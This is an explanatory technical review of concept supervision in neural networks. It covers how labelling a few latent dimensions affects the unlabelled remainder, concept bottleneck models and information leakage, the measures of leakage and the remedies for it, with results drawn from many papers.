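# How supervising a few latent dimensions changes the unsupervised rest of a representation

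## How part of a representation is supervised, and how the rest can be affected

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, through a series of intermediate vectors of numbers called activations. Each of these vectors is a representation of the input, and its coordinates are the latent dimensions. Ordinary training does not specify what any one dimension stands for. In concept supervision, people label training examples for properties they understand, and an extra term in the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) ties a few chosen dimensions to those labels. Someone inspecting the network then knows which dimensions to read or change for a labelled property. The extra term does not tie the remaining dimensions to any label, but it can still change them, and what they encode about unlabelled properties, because they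 are part of the same network.

The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for things like wing colour and beak shape. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used all 112 to train species classifiers. If a team could afford labels only for wing colour, then wing colour would be a labelled concept, and a mark such as "black wings: yes" on a photograph would be a concept label. Beak shape would be an unlabelled concept, since it is visible in the photographs and useful for telling species apart but absent from the labels.

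To find out where information about beak shape ended up, the team can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts beak shape from the finished network's activations. This requires some beak labels, but only for testing. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. Koh and colleagues make this point about their own probes, which recovered the bird attributes from an ordinary species classifier with about 9% error, compared with 3% for attributes taken directly from supervised dimensions. Failure is weaker evidence, since a more flexible probe might have found the information.

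To test whether the network uses a concept, experimenters set the concept's part of the representation by hand, run the rest of the network, and observe the output. In some of the bird models, they switched an attribute on by setting its score to the 95th percentile of its training values, and off by setting it to the 5th. If the predicted species changes, the output depends on the score.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A), where H(B) is the uncertainty about B, in bits, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning A. If half the birds have black wings, the label "black wings" has one bit of uncertainty. A dimension that determines the label has one bit of mutual information with it, and an unrelated dimension has none. Correlation is a weaker test because it can miss dependence. For example, a number drawn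 symmetrically around zero has no correlation with its own square, though it determines the square completely. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses mutual information because it is zero only for independent variables. However, it can only be estimated for long vectors of continuous activations.

### Three set-ups

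Write the representation as z = (s, r), where s holds the supervised dimensions and r, the remainder, holds all the others. The loss has the form

L = L_main(z) + λ · L_concept(s, c)

where L_main measures error on the network's actual job, L_concept measures the mismatch between s and the concept labels c, and the weight λ sets how much the labels count. Three common set-ups fit this pattern. They differ mainly in what the output may draw on.

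A concept bottleneck model predicts the labelled concepts first and computes its answer from those predictions alone, so r is empty at that layer. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training one. In independent training, one part learns to map photographs to concepts, and the other separately learns to map the true concept labels to species. In sequential training, the concept part is trained first, and the species part then learns from its predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training minimises the weighted sum above for both parts at once, which lets the species loss reshape the concepts. On the bird task, species error was 19.9% with joint training, 24.0% with independent and 24.3% with sequential, compared with 17.5% for a standard network trained without concept labels. In a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, the concept dimensions of a joint model with a very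 small λ (0.01) had drifted from their labels, and the model got slightly worse when the experimenters replaced its concept predictions with the correct values.

A strict bottleneck containing only wing colour would be very poor at distinguishing 200 species. Many designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unlabelled dimensions alongside the concepts, so that the prediction becomes ŷ = f(s, r).

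The semi-supervised variational autoencoder is trained mainly to rebuild its input. An encoder compresses the photograph into latent variables, and a decoder reconstructs the photograph from them. "Variational" means that the encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent values, and that the loss penalises distributions far from a simple default, the prior. *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014) splits the latent variables into a class s, which is labelled for some training images, and a free continuous vector r. The model is p(x, s, r) = p(s) p(r) p(x | s, r), with s and r independent under the prior. For a labelled image, the loss takes the class as given. For an unlabelled image, it averages over every possible class, weighted by the probability that the encoder assigns to each. This loss alone would train the encoder's classifier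 only on unlabelled images, so the paper adds a classification loss with a weight α, which corresponds to λ. Very few labels can be enough. *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models* (Siddharth, Paige and colleagues, 2017) used labels for 100 of 50,000 handwritten digits and left ten dimensions free for everything else about the image. In a bird version, s would be wing colour, and r would have to hold beak, pose, lighting and the branch the bird is sitting on.

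An auxiliary loss requires the least change to an ordinary network. The designer adds a second output, or head, that predicts wing colour from a hidden layer that the species output also uses. Here s is whatever direction in the layer the head relies on, and r is the rest of the layer. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a small network to steer a simulated car and gave it eight extra outputs, such as the position of the road's edges. Its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. Koh and colleagues tried an auxiliary loss on the birds and got 16.2% species error, lower than for any of their bottlenecks. However, this design doesn't allow the simple intervention, because editing the head's wing-colour prediction doesn't change the predicted species. Some auxiliary losses use no head and act directly on the layer's geometry, for instance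 by pulling labelled examples towards an anchor, a direction fixed before training.

### Three routes from the labels to the remainder

The concept loss contains s and not r, so its gradient with respect to r is zero. Its influence arrives indirectly, and the most general route runs through shared weights. The same encoder weights θ usually produce both parts, and one training step changes them by

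Δθ = −η (∂L_main/∂θ + λ · ∂L_concept/∂s · ∂s/∂θ)

where η is the step size. Once θ has moved, r comes out different too. If the wing-colour labels sharpen an early filter for feather edges, every beak feature built on that filter shifts with it.

The shift may well be useful. *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time with Backpropagation* describes "eavesdropping", in which a network learns a feature from a task where it is easy to learn and can also use it for a task where it is hard to learn. The labelled and free variables in semi-supervised autoencoders are coupled in the same way. They look independent in the equations but share encoder parameters, so they "act to regularize one another", as *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders* (2016) puts it. The coupling is limited, however, because some hidden units specialise in one task and, as Caruana points out, their connections from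 other tasks stay weak. Labels also change only what lies upstream of them. In *A Shared Latent for Partially-Labeled Multi-Task Facial Affect Recognition* (2026), where most video frames have labels for only some tasks, a label adjusts its own head and the shared layers but not the other heads.

A second route is the main loss, which falls when r carries useful information that s lacks. Wing colour alone does not identify a species, so error remains until the representation also carries beak shape. The general condition is concept incompleteness, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses as a conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) well above zero. This means that the input X contains substantial information about the answer Y beyond what the concepts C provide. Zabounidis and colleagues built an example from CIFAR-100, whose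 100 image classes fall into 20 groups of five. With the group as the only labelled concept, a perfect bottleneck would be right one time in five, and any accuracy beyond that has to come from r.

The main loss does not depend on where the missing information is encoded, and this causes most of the problems. Under joint training with no side channel, beak shape can reach the output only through s. With a side channel, nothing in the main loss stops r from encoding wing colour a second time. Zabounidis and colleagues call such overlap, in either direction, concept-residual leakage. Debot and Marra (2025) observe in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that, at the extreme, the output could depend on the side channel alone. Complete labels do not prevent these problems. In Debot and Marra's example, the target is true when exactly one of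 two labelled concepts is present. A linear output layer cannot compute that from the two concepts, so when the model is trained to high accuracy, r supplies part of the answer even though the labels already contain all of it.

Designers can also deliberately penalise the overlap between r and s. Zabounidis and colleagues test three methods. Whitening rescales the joined vector (s, r) in each batch to remove correlations between its coordinates, or to reduce them if the procedure is stopped early. A covariance penalty adds up squared covariances between concept and remainder dimensions and leaves correlations among the concepts alone. Neither method detects non-linear dependence, so the third penalises an estimated bound on mutual information. A helper network learns to predict r from s, and the penalty grows with how much better it predicts on true pairs than on mismatched ones. Debot and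 Marra instead penalise the model's reliance on r. They compare the model's output with its output when r no longer depends on the photograph, and penalise the difference. A duplicate of wing colour could remain in r under that penalty if the output made little use of it.

A strong enough independence penalty removes the duplicate of wing colour from r, but also some of the unlabelled concept, beak shape. The two are correlated across species (crows, for example, have black wings and stout beaks), so r cannot fully encode beak shape and still be independent of wing colour.

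### What can become of an unlabelled concept

Beak shape may end up hidden in s, usually in the soft score. A soft score is a probability, such as 0.93 for "black wings", while a hard score is a yes or no. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using points from four clusters arranged so that the concept label did not help predict the target. A simple classifier predicted the target correctly 49.5% of the time from hard scores, which is chance, and 85.6% of the time from soft scores. The soft scores helped because they reflect how far a point lies from the boundary between concept and no concept, and the clusters lay at different distances. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example with real labels, in which a "bang" (fringe) concept also contains hair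 colour, so switching it on or off can have unpredictable effects. Formal measures of leakage compare the information in a score with the information in the true label.

Beak shape may instead remain in r with a dimension or small group of dimensions to itself, which a probe can find and an edit to wing colour doesn't change. Or it may be mixed with other factors, so that a probe on the whole of r recovers it, but every dimension that carries it also carries pose, background, or a copy of wing colour. Clean and mixed information can coexist, as the digit experiments of Siddharth and colleagues show. Changing the digit in s while holding r fixed produced new digits in the same handwriting, so style as a whole was separate from digit identity. But no label or loss term assigned stroke thickness or pen type its own dimension within r.

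Anchoring a labelled concept to a fixed direction may also draw similar unlabelled concepts towards it. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small autoencoders on colours, labelled roughly 0.09% of the examples as red, and pulled those examples towards a fixed direction. Related colours gathered around it. In some runs they also labelled "vibrant" colours, so the red labels did not produce all of the order in those runs.

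Finally, the concept may be lost. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on pictures of zero to eight objects. The main loss trained it to predict its own next representation after an object appeared or vanished, and an auxiliary loss trained it to predict a reward for one particular count. The representations formed nine clusters, one per count, and a decoder could not recover the objects' shape, colour or position from them. When the auxiliary target was instead a set of 256 random linear functions of the image, the decoder could recover position and part of the colour and shape. The paper's theorem guarantees that certain distinctions survive, but does not require the others to disappear. In the first experiment, no loss term encouraged the encoder to keep those others.

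Researchers disagree about whether extra information in s does any damage as long as interventions still work, and whether labelling a few concepts determines anything about how the others are arranged. On the first question, the prevailing view in the bottleneck literature is that leakage makes labelled dimensions misleading and should be removed. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when labels are incomplete, and that it can be harmless. On the second, Fraser and Wielopolski expect unlabelled concepts to be arranged around an anchor. Siddharth and colleagues instead describe leaving the rest "to be learned in an entangled manner", which fits the view that partial labels leave the rest undetermined.

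## The case that leakage makes labelled dimensions misleading

The usual argument for removing leakage is that it makes people misread scores. Someone who sees a score of 0.83 for "black wings" will take it as the network's confidence that the wings are black. That reading is wrong if the score also depends on beak shape or on the species itself, and the person can't tell from the number. High accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the network can get the wing colour and the species right for every bird while the person misunderstands how the wing score led to the species prediction.

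Espinosa Zarlenga lists the harms that critics attribute to leakage. Explanations become unreliable because the output layer relies on more than the labelled concepts. Interventions become unpredictable because changing a score also changes whatever else the score encoded. The extra information may also be a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere.

### How one score can encode two things

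The concept loss is already small once a soft score is well on the correct side of the middle, which leaves the encoder a range of values to use for something else. Suppose there are four equally common species, and wing colour is the only labelled concept:

| Species | Black wings | Stout beak | "Black wings" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | yes | 0.93 |
| Blackbird | yes | no | 0.83 |
| Cardinal | no | yes | 0.17 |
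| Robin | no | no | 0.07 |

Every score falls on the correct side of 0.5, so the network's accuracy on wing colour is 100%. The true wing label only narrows four species down to two, but the four scores all differ, so an output layer that receives only the score can still identify the species.

Joint training rewards the encoder for this leakage. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If the encoder gave 0.93 to both black-winged species and 0.07 to the other two, the average concept loss would be 0.073. The output layer would then have to guess between two species, so the species loss would be at least ln 2, or 0.693. With the scores in the table, the concept loss rises by 0.057 to 0.129, but the species loss can fall by about 0.693, almost to zero.

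The weight λ on the concept loss would have to exceed 12 before this trade stopped lowering the total loss. On the bird photographs, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used a weight of 0.01. Even a very large weight would not prevent leakage. If the encoder gave crows 0.93 and blackbirds 0.92, and did the same in mirror image for the other two, a sufficiently sensitive output layer could still tell the species apart. The extra concept loss would be only about 0.005, so λ would have to exceed roughly 128 to outweigh the benefit.

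The encoder can also spread the code over several scores. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, imagine an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both cats and dogs. The encoder can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, so the output layer can tell them apart by comparing the two scores. A person would see two high scores in both cases and not know why the answers differed.

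Interventions go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the network in the table correctly classifies a blackbird, and an expert then confirms that the bird's wings are black. Switching the attribute on by Koh and colleagues' 95th-percentile rule sets its score to 0.93, which changes the network's answer to "crow".

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, distinguish two forms of leakage, and both appear in this example. Write Cᵢ for the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ for its learned score or vector, and Y for the answer. Inter-concept leakage means that the representation of one concept contains more information about another concept than the true labels share:

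I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Wing colour and beak shape are independent in the table, so the right-hand side is zero. The wing score determines beak shape completely, so the left-hand side is one bit. Task leakage is the same comparison with the answer in place of the other concept:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

The true wing label gives one bit of information about the species, and the wing score gives two. Only the excess over what the true label gives counts as leakage, because real concepts are correlated. If black-winged birds usually have stout beaks, for example, even a wing score without leakage should predict beak shape to some extent.

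### The experiments of 2021

Two groups showed in 2021 that this happens in trained networks. Margeloiu and colleagues reused the knee x-rays, 36,369 images with a grade for the severity of arthritis and ten clinical concepts. They shrank the bottleneck to a single concept, jointly trained a model for each of the ten, and compared each model with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. If a score contained only its concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle. Across the ten concepts, the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50 on the grade, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the oracles.

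With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, barely better than with the best single concept. The oracle's error fell to 0.16, because the true concepts together describe the grade well. With only one concept, the joint models evidently used its score to transmit the grade.

Margeloiu and colleagues also traced which pixels influenced each concept in the bird models. The "wing pattern" score responded to the whole bird under both joint and independent training. This is weaker evidence, and they acknowledge that the tracing methods may not suit bottleneck models.

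Even though the sequential model's encoder never sees the final task, the model did better than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09. For those concepts, its scores were slightly more informative than the true labels. The researchers still considered such models largely safe because their errors stayed close to the oracle's.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed why labelled dimensions can mislead. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so both labels were "no" for every image. They froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two concept scores. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

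The encoder was never trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones, but its scores still carried that information because different digits lie at different distances from the boundary between "four" and "not four". The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main axis along which the images vary, and position on that axis alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler classifier, it was 67.3% accurate with soft scores and 50.5% accurate with hard ones.

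A bottleneck can predict well even when its concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, a network predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92.4% accuracy from the soft scores and 78.3% from the hard ones. Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a bottleneck's concepts are relevant. In their medical example, one can't conclude that tremor and Parkinson's disease occur together in the data just because a "tremor" score predicts the disease.

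Another of their experiments shows what happens to an unlabelled concept. They generated data from three independent quantities, trained models to decide whether at least two were positive, and supplied concept labels for the signs of only two. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network given the two true labels reached 0.875, while a jointly trained bottleneck with two scores reached 0.999. The bottleneck's labelled dimensions also carried information about the missing concept. Each score predicted the sign of the third quantity with an AUC of about 0.75, although the concept it stood for was independent of that quantity.

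Even when all three signs had labels, each sign's score predicted the other two signs with an AUC above 0.6. In a further test with digits, removing correlations between the concept representations did not eliminate this kind of leakage, because uncorrelated representations can still share information.

### Putting a number on leakage

The 2021 tests worked because their designers knew how little the true labels could contribute. Measuring leakage in an ordinary model is harder because the true labels are supposed to be informative and the scores are continuous.

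Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a conditional quantity,

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

which is the information that the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows all the true concepts. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. The difference between their average losses on held-out data is the estimated leakage.

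This is a stricter test than the inequality for task leakage. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y) = I(Y; Ĉ | C) − I(Y; C | Ĉ)

The last term is the useful concept information missing from the scores. In the bird table it is zero, and both methods give one bit of leakage. But a worse wing detector might lose half a bit about wing colour and add half a bit about beak shape. The simple difference would then be zero, while the conditional measure would still give half a bit of leakage.

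To validate the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data with an adjustable amount of leakage. Part of a long feature vector determined the true concepts, and some of the remaining features went into both the artificial scores and the answer. They varied the number of examples (500 to 10,000), features (500 or 2,500) and concepts (50 or 200), along with the noise, over 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, though how steadily depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Some estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. The experiment therefore supports using the measure to compare models more than relying on any single value. The scores were also constructed by formula, and apart from a preliminary check on jointly trained bottlenecks, the measure has not yet been tested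 on concepts that real networks learn.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* asks what happens when a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data, supplies the concept labels in place of human experts. Its LEAK score builds on the logic of the missing fours and fives. It ranks the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. For each number ℓ from one up to the total k, it trains two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one using true labels and one using the model's scores. The gap between them is the difference in F1, a measure of classification accuracy that balances false alarms against misses. Then

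LEAK = (1 / kZ) · Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

where Z rescales the result to a maximum of 1. Concepts that should be nearly useless early in the ranking produce a large gap if they have absorbed information about the answer.

The results in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* vary widely between datasets. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes, a bottleneck with human labels scored 0.41, and four designs with labels from foundation models scored 0.42, 0.53, 0.92 and 0.99. On the birds, the human-labelled bottleneck instead scored highest, at 0.10, while the same four designs scored 0.01 or 0.02. On synthetic images of coloured shapes, the foundation-model designs ranged from 0.06 to 0.81.

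A low LEAK score means only that the learned concepts predict the answer no better than the true ones, which can also happen when the learned concepts are poor. One design scored 0.01 on the bird data with an F1 of 0.27 for species. A high score can come from faulty labels rather than leakage. If a foundation model mislabels neckties according to the wearer's gender, the resulting "necktie" score will predict gender better than real neckties do. This misleads a reader just as badly as leakage, and even a bottleneck that learned the labels perfectly would reproduce it.

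*Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives another reason for caution about low leakage scores. It measures task leakage and inter-concept leakage in four designs, each trained once. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and 0.012, respectively. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, scored about twice as high on both (0.098 and 0.024), which fits the common complaint that richer representations leave more room for leakage. A probabilistic design scored higher still. An energy-based design scored almost zero on both because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts, so its clean concept predictions don't explain its answers.

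### Why an accurate concept is not yet a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces this leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires the component zⱼ to be sufficient in the statistical sense, meaning that it contains enough information to predict concept cⱼ. No term requires zⱼ to be minimal, meaning that it contains nothing else. A component that encoded the entire photograph would satisfy the loss perfectly if one could read wing colour from it. Better concept accuracy, which most work on bottlenecks reports, therefore cannot rule out leakage.

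Their remedy adds the missing requirement as a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information the component contains about the input once the concept's value is known. In practice, the designer fixes a target value for each answer, +3 for "black wings" and −3 for "not black", and the penalty grows with the squared distance between a bird's component and its target. The component also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the output layer can't make much use of small differences that remain. If crows sat at 3.2 and blackbirds at 2.8, the penalty would pull both towards 3 and the noise would blur any remaining difference. The fixed targets also tell a user what value to set in an intervention, so the user doesn't need to take a percentile from the training data.

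To test the penalty, Almudévar and colleagues withheld the labels of some properties and measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the labelled concepts could. On MPI3D, a set of images of a robot arm holding objects, the task was to predict the object's shape, and the withheld property was the arm's horizontal position. On the bird images, they used twelve attribute groups as concepts and withheld fifteen. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes, they used 64 of 143 attributes as concepts. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of uncertainty removed, where lower means less leakage, and the second is accuracy on the final task.

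| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 35.0 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

The ordinary bottleneck hardly differs from a network without concept labels, which is good support for the paper's title. The penalty works completely on the synthetic images but does much less on photographs. Even at full strength, it removed only about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, and the drop on the birds was comparable to the variation between runs. Concept accuracy barely fell, from 96.3% to 95.8% on the birds.

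Bottlenecks also kept information irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, a synthetic set of coloured objects in a room, the ordinary bottleneck removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about viewing angle, which does not help to identify the object's shape. The penalty reduced this to zero at every strength tested. This leakage can't come from pressure to predict the answer. It fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that scores preserve the layout of the data by default.

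On Shapes3D with the weak penalty, the measured information about the withheld properties fell to 2.5%, but accuracy on shape stayed at 100%. Models restricted to hard concepts reached only about 30%, roughly what the labels support. The representation therefore still contained the answer in some form that measuring the withheld properties did not detect.

In practice, designers have no labels for the withheld properties, so they cannot compute these percentages. Almudévar and colleagues found that the oracle impurity score can partly substitute for them. It needs only the labelled concepts and compares how well the learned and the true concepts predict one another. Its rank correlation with leakage across models was between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets.

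### What the remedies cost

Thresholding every score into a yes or no removes the in-between values, so the crow and the blackbird both become "yes". In 2022, Havasi and colleagues compared such hard bottlenecks with soft ones on the birds, using all 112 attributes, which by their measure contain all the information about species in the photographs. The joint soft model with λ = 0.01 identified the species correctly for 82.1% of birds, but it got all 112 attributes right for only 0.1%. The hard model identified the species correctly for 79.5% and got all the attributes right for 68.0%. When the experimenters supplied true concept values, the hard model improved and the jointly trained soft models quickly got worse.

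Not all of that difference in attributes is due to leakage. The soft model with independent training also got every attribute right for only 48.1% of birds, even though its encoder was trained without species labels and so could not have learned to leak them. The hard model was trained for 150 passes through the data, compared with 60 for the soft ones, and had a more flexible output layer. The interventions are better evidence because they compare each model with itself.

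Part of the gap in species accuracy had a harmless cause. A hard bottleneck that predicts each concept separately cannot represent the fact that fur and scales exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues fixed this by letting each prediction depend on the ones before it, which raised species accuracy to 81.7% and the share of birds with every attribute right to 81.4%. On a second dataset, of hospital records, the change made each training pass about six times slower.

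Thresholding also discards genuine uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept helped predict the class. Hard scores gave 51.9% accuracy. They then switched off random neurons at prediction time, took a hard yes or no from each of many such passes, and averaged the votes. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, while on data where the concept was irrelevant it stayed at chance, as it should when nothing leaks. When they averaged soft scores in the same way, the leak remained. These were small artificial datasets. An average of votes can also still take many values, so a network trained to exploit it might still leak information.

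Hard values alone don't prevent leakage, as the random concepts showed. A bottleneck with 112 yes-or-no values can hold up to 112 bits, far more than the 7.6 needed to pick one species out of 200. Much of the protection in the hard bottlenecks of Havasi and colleagues must therefore come from training the encoder only on concept labels, with no reward for encoding species.

Independent training relies on the same separation and keeps the soft scores. The output layer is never trained on soft scores, so it cannot learn that 0.83 means "blackbird". The scores may still contain the extra information, as the missing fours and fives showed, and a probe could find it. In Havasi and colleagues' comparison, independently trained soft models improved under intervention but reached only 72.8% accuracy on species, compared with 82.7% for the best joint model.

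These bird figures all come from a complete set of concepts. With incomplete concepts, the accuracy lost by limiting leakage depends on how much task-relevant information the labels leave out. Almudévar and colleagues also tested the hard design with linked predictions on their reduced concept sets. Its accuracy was 2.1 percentage points below the ordinary bottleneck's on the birds (75.5% against 77.6%) and 4.9 points below on CIFAR-10. On MPI3D, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.2%, about the same as with the strongest minimality penalty. The labelled concepts there contain little information about the object's shape, so most of the original accuracy had come from leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottlenecks on the birds with progressively fewer concepts and likewise found that accuracy fell most in designs that limit task leakage, such as independent training.

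*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) may well avoid this trade-off for inter-concept leakage. It penalises information about the input in the concept representation while preserving information about the answer, and it reports higher accuracy and much less leakage across six kinds of bottleneck and three datasets. However, its two impurity scores measure how concepts mix with one another, and an objective that preserves information about the answer creates no pressure to remove task leakage. Reducing inter-concept leakage would not help with MPI3D, where the accuracy depended on information that the labels lack.

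Almudévar and colleagues accept the loss of accuracy and argue that it shouldn't count against their method, since the extra accuracy came from information that the concepts didn't describe. That position is reasonable for someone who has to justify each decision by its stated concepts, such as a doctor grading an x-ray. For users who also need the accuracy, Havasi and colleagues propose keeping the concepts hard and putting the missing information in a side channel. With incomplete concepts, their side-channel models matched the accuracy of the leaky joint model. Interventions on the hospital records worked as well as in a hard model trained on every concept. On the birds, they worked less well only when the model had trained on one or two groups of attributes.

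## The case that leaked information can be harmless and useful

Havasi and colleagues use side channels to keep unlabelled information available without hiding it in the concept scores. In a 2026 position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga generalizes this compromise, arguing that designers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

The argument is that labelling every photograph for every useful property is expensive, and nobody can list in advance all the concepts a future task will need. Foundation models can supply concepts, but bottlenecks built on them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. Designers must therefore accept either leakage or lower accuracy, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people put accuracy first.

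Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when the concepts are incomplete, even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions. This point is weaker, because a leak-free model's answer follows entirely from its stated concepts, even when the answer is poor.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

What matters on this view is whether the leaked information stays apart from whatever an intervention changes. Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of each concept into two parts, Ĉᵢ = (C̄ᵢ, Rᵢ). An intervention overwrites C̄ᵢ and leaves Rᵢ alone. Write R for all the untouched parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions, and the first is sufficiency:

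I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

For someone who already knows the true labelled concepts, R must reveal as much about the answer as the whole photograph would. The second condition is localization:

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The part of the representation that an intervention overwrites must add as much information about the answer, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

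The four species from the previous section show how each condition can fail. When a single wing score also encodes beak shape, correcting the score erases the beak information. Sufficiency then fails, because it requires one bit from R and R is empty. If the score encodes only wing colour and a free activation encodes beak shape, each provides one bit and both conditions hold. If the free activation encodes the species itself, sufficiency still holds but localization fails, because the wing score adds no further information. The output layer could then make its prediction without using the wing score, in which case correcting the score would have no effect.

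Both conditions describe the representation, not the output layer that uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that a hybrid bottleneck, which places free activations next to the concept scores, may satisfy both conditions and still not respond to corrections. The conditions only make it possible for a suitable output layer to be both accurate and responsive.

### Training with the true concepts inserted

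To obtain such an output layer, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training:

L_int = E[−log P_f(y | g(x | C := c))]

Here g is the encoder and f is the output layer. The encoder processes the photograph, the true labels replace all the concept scores, and the output layer predicts the species from those labels and R. The extra pass through the output layer lengthened training by about 10% for one design.

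With the best possible output layer, the loss equals H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). The data fix the first term, so training can lower the loss only by putting more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. This gives sufficiency but not localization, because a free activation that encodes the whole species would also minimize the loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga relies on simplicity bias for localization. Gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions before more complicated ones. If the true wing colour always arrives at the same position, the output layer can read it there, and the encoder only has to supply the rest. Encoding wing colour again in R would be redundant. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

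The best evidence comes from an ordinary bird classifier. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer to 22 concepts and trained it with the intervention loss but no concept loss, so nothing directly penalised a mismatch between a neuron's value and its label. The trained network still responded to corrections, and the neurons' own values predicted their concepts with a mean AUC of 80.79%. The inserted labels likely train the output layer to treat a certain neuron as wing colour, which lets the encoder lower the species loss by giving that neuron suitable values. The labels were used in training, so the network did not discover the concepts unaided. Its mean AUC was also well below the roughly 94% that a concept loss achieves on the same task.

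Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) had seen a similar effect in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. Their model still responded to corrections without the concept loss, as long as they kept another loss for predicting the answer from the true concepts.

### Concept embeddings and random interventions

Some earlier designs already trained with true concepts inserted. The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, computes two vectors for each concept from the photograph, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It mixes them according to the predicted probability p̂:

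ĉ = p̂ c⁺ + (1 − p̂) c⁻

To correct the concept, a user sets p̂ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so either can carry information about beak shape, and the correction doesn't erase it. During training, a procedure called RandInt replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as approximately minimising the intervention loss.

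*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) points out that RandInt penalises a wrong answer equally no matter how many concepts someone has corrected, so training doesn't reward the model for doing better with more help. RandInt also treats every concept as equally likely to receive a correction. The paper proposes a replacement that learns a policy for choosing which concepts to ask about and simulates those requests during training.

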